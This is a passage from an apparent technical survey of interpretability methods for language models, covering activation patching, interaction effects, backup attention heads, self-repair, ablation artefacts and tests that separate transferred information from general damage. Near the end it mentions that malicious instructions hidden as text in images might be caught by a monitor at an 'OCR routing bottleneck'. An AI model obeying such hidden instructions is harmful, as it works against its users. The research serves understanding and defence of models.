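| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 3% |
| L5H5 | Induction head: helps to locate the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 29% |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition head: steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 33% |
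| L10H7 | Negative name mover: works against the answer | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | −34% |

L9H9 resembles one input of an OR gate. Restoring it alone recovers 70% of the total effect, but corrupting it alone removes only 8%. It ranks first of 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

L5H5 and L8H6 have the opposite pattern, with large noising effects and almost no denoising effect. This is partly because the chosen corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary" or "John". Restoring L5H5 can recover the position of the repeated name, but later heads still have no "Mary" in the sentence to copy. As with "Nobel Peace", a large INT is weak evidence about whether L5H5 is the only route for the information it carries.

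The noising effects show that no single head in GPT-2 small is a necessary bottleneck for the information that decides between the two names. Corrupting L8H6 had the largest effect of any head, but it still left about two thirds of the logit difference. The inserted activation came from a sentence with other names, so it could not have supplied the information favoring "Mary". That information must have reached the output by other routes.

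The whole circuit isn't a bottleneck either, although ablating it does more damage than ablating a bottleneck would. Corrupting its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone also had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads account for the gap. With the circuit intact, corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. With the circuit corrupted, corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been favouring the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. If the circuit were the sole route, corrupting it would lower the logit difference by exactly the total effect of 3.68, and the state of the other heads would then make no difference.

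Scores for single heads could not have predicted this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the effect of corrupting a set of heads equals the sum of the heads' separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

### What the sign of an interaction can reveal

A negative INT is not enough to identify a backup, even though an OR gate has one. Wang's team labelled eight heads as backup name movers because they had a large direct effect on the output after the team removed the three main name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. But for three of these four, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, corrupting the main name movers changed the noising effect by at most 0.02, so this test did not detect them acting as backups for those heads.

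L10H2 shows the reverse. Its INT is close to zero, at −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main name movers were corrupt. Another backup head, L11H2, went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A single head's INT reflects its interactions with the whole rest of the network, so it cannot be used to identify which other component is involved.

*Slaying the Hydra* tries to isolate a component's effect by corrupting it while holding some later components at their clean values, and averages over different choices of which to hold. When no later components were held, the backup name movers had a larger noising effect than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14), but with this method the main ones had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). The method helps to show what the name movers do in the intact network, but it would be a poor test for a bottleneck, because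 if M affects the output only through a later component, holding that component makes M look irrelevant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a rival account, in which the heads that seem to compensate for a lost component were already opposing its signal in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal ends that opposition rather than switching the heads on. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in the indirect object circuit fitted this pattern. If everything downstream were linear, this opposition would reduce NIE and PIE equally and leave INT at zero, so L9H9's INT of −2.281 also requires some non-linearity.

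Cross-interactions between heads are more specific, but their sign is still ambiguous. The interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues interpret this as a series in which the S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier heads' output. A negative sign would also fit an AND pair, so the evidence for a series comes from Wang's team, which traced the connections separately.

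A positive value can reveal overlap between components that researchers expected to form a chain. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and earlier work had described the early MLPs in that task as mostly a chain. Ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly makes up for the other when only one is ablated, so testing them one at a time understates how much the model needs the pair.

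### How prompts and models change the interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all heads by their average noising effect and again by their average denoising effect, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
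| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The same model and task gave 0.919 or 0.509 depending only on the corrupted prompt. A mathematical bound explains much of this. If δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it at that layer, then

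|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

where K is the greatest curvature of the score, as a function of the residual stream, over the region between the four runs. Similar inputs make both changes small. If the rest of the network is linear over the region, K is zero and so is INT, however different the inputs are.

INT alone can be misleading in a bottleneck test when the two inputs are similar. As the inputs become more alike, INT shrinks with the product of two small changes, while the total effect generally shrinks with their sum. INT can therefore be negligible next to the total effect even when a bypass carries much of the information. PDE does not have this problem because it depends directly on the change in the bypass.

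The problem can also go unnoticed in artificial test models. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 models built this way, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually just add. A method that mistakes AND partners for bottlenecks could score well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

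### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues propose treating INT as a diagnostic that indicates when a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. They advise against removing it by ranking components on PIE instead of NIE. Under that ranking, eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name fall out of the top 26, although the name movers depend on them.

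This view comes from epidemiology. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts two ways an exposure can cause disease by damaging tissue. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, but in the paper's simplified example the damage heals if the reflux stops, so the damage leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. High radiation exposure damages the gonads permanently, and infertility follows even if the exposure ends. The first effect is entirely interaction, and the second is entirely pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference matters to a doctor because stopping the exposure after the damage has occurred helps only in the first case.

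The same contrast separates an AND gate from a sole route. In the reflux example, preventing the damage would prevent every case of cancer, so noising the damage would make it look like a bottleneck. But among people who already have the damage, those whose reflux continues do worse, so reflux still matters when the damage is held fixed. Subtracting the interaction would discard the evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

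An INT clearly different from zero rules out that the component is the only route only if the two inputs form a minimal pair. Most of the large values in the GPT-2 study come from wider pairs, where this inference fails. An INT near zero does not rule out an additive bypass, which only PDE would reveal.

INT also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose M and B each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, starting from zero. INT is then exactly zero in logits. Measured as the probability of the correct answer, the four outputs are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and INT is −0.28. A negative interaction in probabilities may therefore reflect only the curve that converts logits to probabilities. The prediction for a sole route does not depend on the scale, because it requires the noised output to be identical to the corrupted one and the denoised output to be identical to the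 clean one.

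## Backup routes and small ablation effects

The three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, but the model performs almost as well without them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29.

A result like this can answer two easily confused questions. One is whether the component carried the information in the intact run. The other is whether the output needed the component, which is what a claim about a necessary bottleneck asserts. The name movers did carry the name, so a monitor that read these heads could catch it in ordinary runs, but an edit that removed them would not stop the model from giving the name.

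### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have long discussed causes that were not necessary for their effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two standard cases to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the breakage, although the bottle would have broken without it. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the standard usage of "overdetermining causes" is for causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

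Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, because a working main component suppresses the backup's contribution. A network has something like overdetermination when two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, as in the OR gate of the previous section. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown overdetermination in a large language model, where components that do the same job usually add their effects together, so each makes a measurable difference.

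Mueller expects single ablations to find the main component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup, but they will miss both if the backup compensates completely. For example, if Billy's rock always breaks the bottle when Suzy's doesn't, the bottle will still break if Suzy is prevented from throwing. A researcher who looks only at the bottle will then miss both throws.

### How self-repair shrinks the measured loss

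Self-repair occurs when later components change their output in response to a component's removal, making the final loss smaller than the removed component's own contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

The researchers first ran the model normally and converted each layer's output directly into logits to measure that layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the rest of the model run, and measured the direct effects again. In their examples, removing attention layer 18 this way made attention layer 20 contribute more to the preferred answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it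 less. The contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total loss from ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total loss was smaller because later layers compensated, though only partially on average. They called this the Hydra effect. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

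Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned this into exact accounts. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect object task and split the result as

fall in logit difference = direct contribution lost − repair

Repair after an ablation has three parts: some heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less, other heads and MLPs change their contributions, and the final normalisation step rescales the result. The table compares two Pythia models, trained on the same data, at the same direct loss.

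| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost (logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset by weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Offset by other components and normalisation | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Fall in logit difference | −0.05 (a slight gain) | 0.38 |

Equal damage therefore did not harm the small model but greatly harmed the large one. Much of this difference comes from the suppressing heads. They lowered the answer's logit by about 1.1 in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the intact large one, so there was little suppression for the damage to remove in the large model.

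### Repair without a second route

Researchers disagree about how self-repair works. In what Ahmad and colleagues call the most systematic study before their own, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of late neurons. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism, which is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

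The disagreement matters here because released opposition need not carry any information about the source. Suppose the source is 1 in the clean input and −1 in the corrupted one. M copies it, and a later component C reads only M and outputs −0.5 × M. The output is M + C, so it is 0.5 on the clean input and −0.5 on the corrupted one. If we run the clean input with M's corrupted activation, M's direct contribution falls by 2, C's rises by 1, and the output falls by 1 to −0.5. C offsets half of the direct loss, but the output is still the same as on the corrupted input, so M is the only route.

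A loss smaller than a component's direct contribution is not evidence of a bypass. To look for one, a researcher has to compare the noising effect with the total effect of changing the input. To test whether C is a real backup, the researcher can hold M fixed, change the source, and see whether C's output changes.

Ahmad and colleagues' own data show both opposition and a bypass. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that contributed strongly to the verdict. They then weakened, removed or reversed the signal in these neurons and measured 81 directions that later parts of the models write. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the signal:

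contribution = own + γ × signal

Here γ is negative for 52 directions, which oppose the main neurons, and positive for 16. The "own" term is what remains when the main neurons carry no information about the verdict. The part that differs between true and false statements must have come by another route.

Much of the information bypassed the main neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The margin in favour of the right verdict, summed over a true statement and its false partner, was 7.78. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the neuron's activations between the two statements. If the neuron had been the only route, the swap would have reversed the verdicts and given a margin of −7.78, but the margin was still 3.67. They describe the neuron as carrying about half of the effect, on a scale where 100% corresponds to a margin of zero.

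### When a small effect refutes necessity

If a component were the only route for the information, noising it on a minimal pair would have the same effect as changing the source. A small effect therefore shows that the component is not a necessary bottleneck, whether another route was already active or became active only after the swap.

This inference holds only if the intervention removed the information. Mean ablation with a badly chosen reference set does not remove it, and edits to a few directions can leave some of it behind. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* derived the directions to remove from differences in a component's activations between paired inputs. The target was to cover 90% of the squared differences, so even an edit that met this target could leave 10% in place. If the model still works after such an edit, it may be using what remains.

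The replacement value can also favour the right answer by default. The same work explains how, using an idealised network in which each component adds an amount to a score whose sign decides the answer. If a component adds p on input A and q on input B, inserting its activation from A while the network runs on B changes the score by p − q, the contrast between the inputs. Ablating the component on B removes q, its level on that input, so the score changes by −q.

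Suppose two components each add 1 to the score on A and −0.5 on B, so the total scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either one on B raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. This looks like self-repair because either component seems sufficient and neither seems necessary, but the remaining component's output didn't change to compensate for the ablation.

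Ablating a component can also have no effect on an input when the component is the only route for the information. For example, if the component adds 2 to the score on input A and 0 on input B, and a constant adds −1, the scores are 1 and −1. Setting the component's output to zero on B changes nothing because it is already zero. Only ablating it on A, which lowers that score to −1, shows that the network can no longer distinguish the inputs.

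Something close to this happened in a trained network from the same study. Small transformers had to look up a symbol in a list, and a marker showed whether the symbol was plain or in code. When a single direction was removed from one attention head, one network wrongly decoded 93% of the plain symbols but still gave the right answer on 96.3% of the coded ones. Testing only coded symbols would have made the head seem unnecessary.

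A test on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model, gave a similar result, although it used only one pair of prompts. The model had to name the fruit missing from a list, which was "Mango" in the clean prompt and "Orange" in the corrupted one. The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. With layer 12's attention output set to zero, the clean score was still about 8.7, but the corrupted score rose to about 0.1. The gap between the prompts shrank from about 20 to 8.6, so the layer mattered a good deal on both, but some of the information still bypassed it. The two results together suggest that zeroing the layer also pushed the model towards "Mango" whatever the prompt, which would explain why the layer seems dispensable on the clean prompt and indispensable on the corrupted one.

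Zero ablation can strengthen the signal for the correct answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 5 on false ones, setting it to 0 on a true statement moves it further from its value on false statements. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing activations with their average has the same problem on individual prompts, even when the average is neutral over the whole dataset. Testing both the true and the false statement in each pair would expose this problem.

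The arithmetic of levels and contrasts assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* tested this assumption in five trained networks. For each set of components, it measured how far the edited network's score was from a prediction that ignores interactions. In the first 14 configurations, a cutoff in interaction size seemed to separate the sets where the idealised model predicted the network's answers well from those where it predicted them poorly. The paper then fixed that cutoff and applied it to all 39 possible configurations. Nine did not fit the cutoff, including six of the 25 new ones. Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions (rank correlation −0.83), but there is no particular interaction size at which the simple arithmetic stops working.

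### Looking for backups after the main route is gone

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), searches for components that start to matter once others are missing. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice:

growth = effect with the primary set removed − effect with the primary set intact

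The effect here is how much the model's whole output distribution changes, so the method does not require a known right answer. Subtraction matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so researchers can distinguish the two only by removing the primary set.

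The test for CoAx was to find, among 141 candidate heads, the eight backup name movers that Wang's team had identified. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Single ablation scored 0.603, the best method using only the intact model scored 0.665, and CoAx scored 0.941. CoAx's score fell to 0.40 when it instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

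This test somewhat favored CoAx, because the primary set was already known and Wang's team had found the backups in much the same way. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the selected heads compensate for lost name movers. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result varied widely between random sets.

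The method's results are weaker elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, growth agreed with independently measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

One working backup refutes a claim of necessity, but failing to find one does little to support it. As Mueller points out, a complete search would have to test every combination of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three, not counting MLPs. CoAx avoids most of this work by removing the primary set and then testing one candidate at a time. However, if two backups can each replace the other, the effect of ablating either one may not grow much.

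The information may also be spread over far more components than a researcher thinks to test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding what followed the current token last time. Ablating the five strongest in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 heads removed 97.1%, while ablating the same number outside it removed 2.9%. However, the group contained nearly half the model's heads, so this result is little help in identifying which of them a smaller search should have included.

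A failed search for a backup is stronger evidence that none exists when the search is more likely to find a backup that does exist. If a researcher gives a backup a 1/2 chance of existing, and the search would find half of those that exist, failure lowers that probability only to 1/3. Researchers can roughly estimate the search's success rate by planting a known backup in a test model, or by looking for documented ones as Gong and colleagues did, though the rate may be much lower in an unfamiliar model.

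A researcher can hold M fixed and change the source without first finding the backup, because any open route can then affect the output. This test can still miss a backup that activates only when M is inactive, because a corrupted activation keeps M active with the wrong information. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test with M held at zero or at an average value, changing the source each time.

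## Telling lost information from general damage

Holding a component at zero or at an average value removes information, but it can also disrupt the rest of the network. General damage is performance lost because an intervention disrupts the computation, not because it removes the source information. After an ablation, lost information and general damage can have the same effect on task performance. A model that has lost the name it needs will guess, and a model whose later layers receive an activation they cannot process may also guess.

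Swapping activations between two inputs is more informative because the inserted activation carries a different value of the source information, so the researcher can predict a specific wrong answer. If the output changes to that answer, the swap has produced transfer. In bidirectional damage, performance falls in both swap directions, and the output does not move towards the inserted value.

Bidirectional damage does not appear to have a standard definition. Papers tend to use "bidirectional" to describe the procedure, whatever its result. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses it for moving neuron activations from AI-written text into runs on human-written text, and vice versa.

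### A swap between two answers

Suppose a model chooses among four answers and is right 94% of the time, both on inputs whose answer is A and on inputs whose answer is B. A researcher swaps one component's activations between the two groups. Three of the possible results are:

| Result | Answers on A inputs | Answers on B inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 94% B, 2% each for A, C and D | 94% A, 2% each for B, C and D |
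| Bidirectional damage | 25% each | 25% each |
| A push towards B | 94% B, 2% each for A, C and D | 94% B, 2% each for A, C and D |

Accuracy falls in both directions under both transfer and damage, to 2% under transfer and 25% under damage, so the size of the drop cannot distinguish them. The researcher can tell them apart by how often the model gives the donor's answer, where the donor is the input that supplied the activation. The last row shows that the researcher needs to test both directions, because on A inputs alone a fixed push towards B looks exactly like transfer.

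Recording answers other than A and B also matters, because with only those two, a damaged model would appear evenly split between them, which could be mistaken for half of a complete transfer.

The two inputs in a minimal pair differ only in the information being tested. If a component is the only route for that information, replacing its activation on one input with its activation on the other, the donor, makes the model produce the donor's output. If swaps in both directions damage the output instead, that is evidence against a sole route, however far performance falls. Such damage could arise when the component carries the donor's information, a bypass still carries the original input's information, and later layers cannot combine the two.

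*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports a swap that did harm without restoring the right answer. Its prompts give a familiar word a new meaning, which the model has to use in its answer. When one of the restored activations came from a different item (the donor), recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was below zero in all five models. Under this swap and a related control, the logit of the right answer fell by 7.6 to 16.9 and that of the familiar wrong answer by 5.3 to 13.7. A researcher who looked only at the wrong answer's logit might have mistaken its fall for a success. Because neither logit measures whether the donor's own answer became more likely, the results establish damage but don't test whether the swap transferred the donor's information.

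A score can also compare whole output distributions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swaps activations both ways between two contexts and computes

swap effectiveness = distance from the swapped output to the original output / distance from the swapped output to the donor's output

The ratio is near zero if the swap did nothing and large if the output moved all the way to the donor's. A value near 1 is ambiguous, because the output could be halfway between the original and donor outputs or far from both by a similar distance, as it might be after general damage.

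### Why a replaced activation can disrupt later layers

Later layers learned to process the combinations of activations that occurred in training, but an intervention can give them a combination that did not. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) identifies two sources of harm from replacing an activation: deletion, which removes the activation's information about the input, and spoofing, which adds false information. Spoofing can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or give it contradictory signals that never occurred in training.

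Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's outputs closest, on average, to the intact model's. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean activation. Because the constant doesn't depend on the input, the replacement removes all the information the component carried about the input.

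No other replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss. Resample ablation, for instance, draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Since all these methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any extra loss to spoofing. They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small in the indirect object task:

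| Replacement | Does the component produce this value itself? | How it can disrupt later layers | Loss for the median component, relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Usually not | Removes a constant part that later layers rely on | About 9 times |
| Mean | Often not | Blends values that never occur together | About 3 times |
| Resample | Yes | Carries facts about another input | About 6 times |
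| Optimal constant | Not necessarily | May still carry weak false information | 1 |

So most of the measured loss under the three older methods was not due to deletion. Replacing each activation with its value on a matched prompt with different names gave a much lower loss, only slightly above that of optimal ablation.

The gap between methods is sometimes smaller. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

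Optimal ablation reduces general damage, but it doesn't test for a bottleneck. The constant it substitutes for the component's output can be far from anything the component produces, and may bias the model toward the most common answer in the data. The researcher still has to hold the component at that constant and change the source of the information.

Replacing part of an activation vector with values from another real activation can still produce a vector outside the natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the circle's right edge with the second coordinate of the point at its top gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, which is outside the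 circle. With enough swaps, some points will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on trained models, and all three produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

Such a departure is harmless if nothing downstream responds to it. It can mislead if it switches on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. They built a small network in which three units read four numbers, each unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and a positive total means class A. The third unit computes

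x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The third unit outputs zero on the two natural class A activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so it plays no part in recognising them. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). On this activation, the first two units output zero and the third outputs 0.5, so the network answers A entirely through a unit it doesn't use for natural class A activations.

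This would count as transfer under the swap test, so an intervention can produce the predicted answer without revealing how the network normally reaches it. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the answer in another. They recommend testing interventions across contexts and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

A bottleneck test on minimal pairs has some protection against this. Suppose the researcher swaps the whole component, and it carries all the source information that matters. Then everything else that affects the output is the same in both runs, so the later layers receive a combination of activations that the donor input itself produces. An unnatural combination arises only if some of the difference between the inputs bypasses the component.

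*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) replaced one model's activations with another model's, and the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.25%. Replacing the activations with zeros was also destructive, so we can infer little from the drop about what the other model's activations contained.

### Counting the donor's answer

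Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, designed a score to separate transfer from damage. Each prompt contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, followed by a passage in one of them, and the model has to give the letter for the passage's language. Each prompt has its own table. If a patch carries over the donor's language, the model should look that language up in the target prompt's table, so each patch predicts a specific wrong letter. The score is

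rate of the predicted letter − average rate of the other two wrong letters

If a patch destroys the computation and the model guesses evenly, every letter has a rate of 0.25 and the score is zero. Comparing the predicted letter's rate with its rate in the clean run would instead show an increase of about 0.25, because an accurate model almost never chooses that letter in the clean run. Mazaheri reports that this comparison produced six false positives in one run of the study.

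The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 64 layers, and replaced the residual stream at the last twelve positions of the prompt. The clean model was right 92% of the time. Mazaheri repeated the experiment with three ways of pairing targets with donors:

| Patched layer | Score | Original answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | About 0 | 91–93% |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 55% |
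| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 17–21% |

The model always chooses among four letters, so these figures also show roughly how often it gives the other wrong answers. At layer 39 it chooses each of the two remaining letters about 3% of the time, so nearly all the lost accuracy went to the donor's answer. From layer 48 it chooses each of them roughly 16–22% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mazaheri concludes that late patches destroy the computation instead of substituting one language for another, although the score stays above zero.

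The score is based on the assumption that a damaged model chooses each letter equally often, but after patches that destroyed the computation, this model chose some letters far more often than others. Correcting for the average imbalance changed the scores by less than 0.02. If every pair were as unbalanced as the worst one, layers 39 to 45 would still pass but layer 36 would not.

Mazaheri also treats low accuracy after a patch as a warning sign, but complete transfer would itself bring accuracy on the original answer close to zero. In Gemma 4 31B, patching layer 40 gave a score of 0.55 to 0.65 and accuracy of 9–15%, which Mazaheri attributes to wholesale copying of the donor's late computation. But these figures leave only about 9–10% for each of the other wrong letters, and the donor's own letter came from a different table. In a sample of 60 pairs from Qwen, the donor's letter matched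 the predicted one only 8 times. If Gemma's pairs were similar, copying a finished answer would rarely have produced the predicted letter, so the result looks more like transfer than damage.

Even clear transfer does not show that the component is the only route for the information. At layer 39, the model still gave the original answer in more than half of the runs. The passage remained in the prompt, where later heads could attend to it again.

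An exploratory screen in the same study looked for effects that change sign when the swap is reversed. This is expected if the swap transfers information, but not if it causes damage in both directions. Of the 52 components tested, only layer 39's attention output had clear effects of opposite sign in the two directions. Moving this output from a prompt that asked for the letter into one that asked the model to continue the passage, a task that uses the language without naming it, made the language more visible in the activations. The reverse move made it less visible. Mazaheri did not correct for testing 52 components, so this result is only tentative.

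The screen also measured visibility with a "lens", which estimates the words an internal activation favours, rather than from the model's answers. In a separate test, patching that attention output from a donor with another language made the model choose the predicted letter in 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the residual stream at the same layer did so in 29 of the 80. A reversal inside the network may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

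### Evidence about attention heads that comes apart

Researchers often assign an attention head a role because ablating it harms a task, its activation contains information about the task, and restoring the activation repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that meet these conditions can also carry a computation into another prompt. The study separates four properties:

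- Necessity: ablating the head harms one family of prompts more than others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read the requested task from the head's activation.
- Ablation reversal: restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt repairs the harm.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for another computation makes the model perform the donor's computation.

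The tests covered three language models with 7–8 billion parameters and five families of short problems on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, plus a sixth family of factual questions as a control. Ablation identified a selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. Classifiers that read each set's activations identified the prompt family with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy. Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation.

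The clock-time problems in Qwen2.5-7B show that a component can have some of these properties without the others. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on any other family of problems. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the harm, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 6%. By the usual standards, this head could pass for the place where the model stores the instruction to add or subtract.

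Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from a subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338. The head's activation had therefore transferred something general about the context rather than the instruction to add.

The paper lists eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring the prompt's activations repaired at least 82% of the harm. None passed the transfer test. In five cases, the likelihood of the donor's answer barely changed or fell, and in the other three, the controls had about as much effect as the real donor.

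A transfer can fail even when the information is present, because the test may not be sensitive enough. Quirke checked the test's sensitivity with states already known to carry a task. Adding one such state to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised success from 27% to 80%, but never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, only one of three training runs formed a compact state that could override the instruction. The intervention detected it, succeeding 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The main experiments tried to make an attention head override an instruction in a full-size model. Neither check tested this, so Quirke does not conclude that such states are absent.

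The first three properties, even together, are weak evidence that a component is a bottleneck. A head that helps the model keep track of the whole prompt could have all three even if the model performs the operation through other routes.

### A text-reading bottleneck in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and many can read writing in a photograph, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) claim to have located an "OCR routing bottleneck" in five such models. The location could matter for security because text hidden in an image can contain malicious instructions, which a monitor at the bottleneck might detect.

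Researchers made a copy of each photograph with the writing painted out and recorded how this changed the model's residual stream. Using principal component analysis, they found the few directions that accounted for most of the change. At chosen layers, they removed these directions from every token's activation and measured accuracy on text reading and on three visual tasks that need no reading.

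| Model and layers | Directions removed | Fall in text reading (percentage points) | Counting (%) | Spatial reasoning (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, intact | – | – | 91.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Layers 17–19 (claimed bottleneck) | 5 | 56.2 | 95.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, intact | – | – | 78.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 |
| Layers 2–3 (claimed bottleneck) | 1 | 76.8 | 69.2 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
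| Layer 2 (claimed bottleneck) | 5 | 54.6 | 29.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Layers 19–22 (control) | 5 | 73.2 | 78.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |

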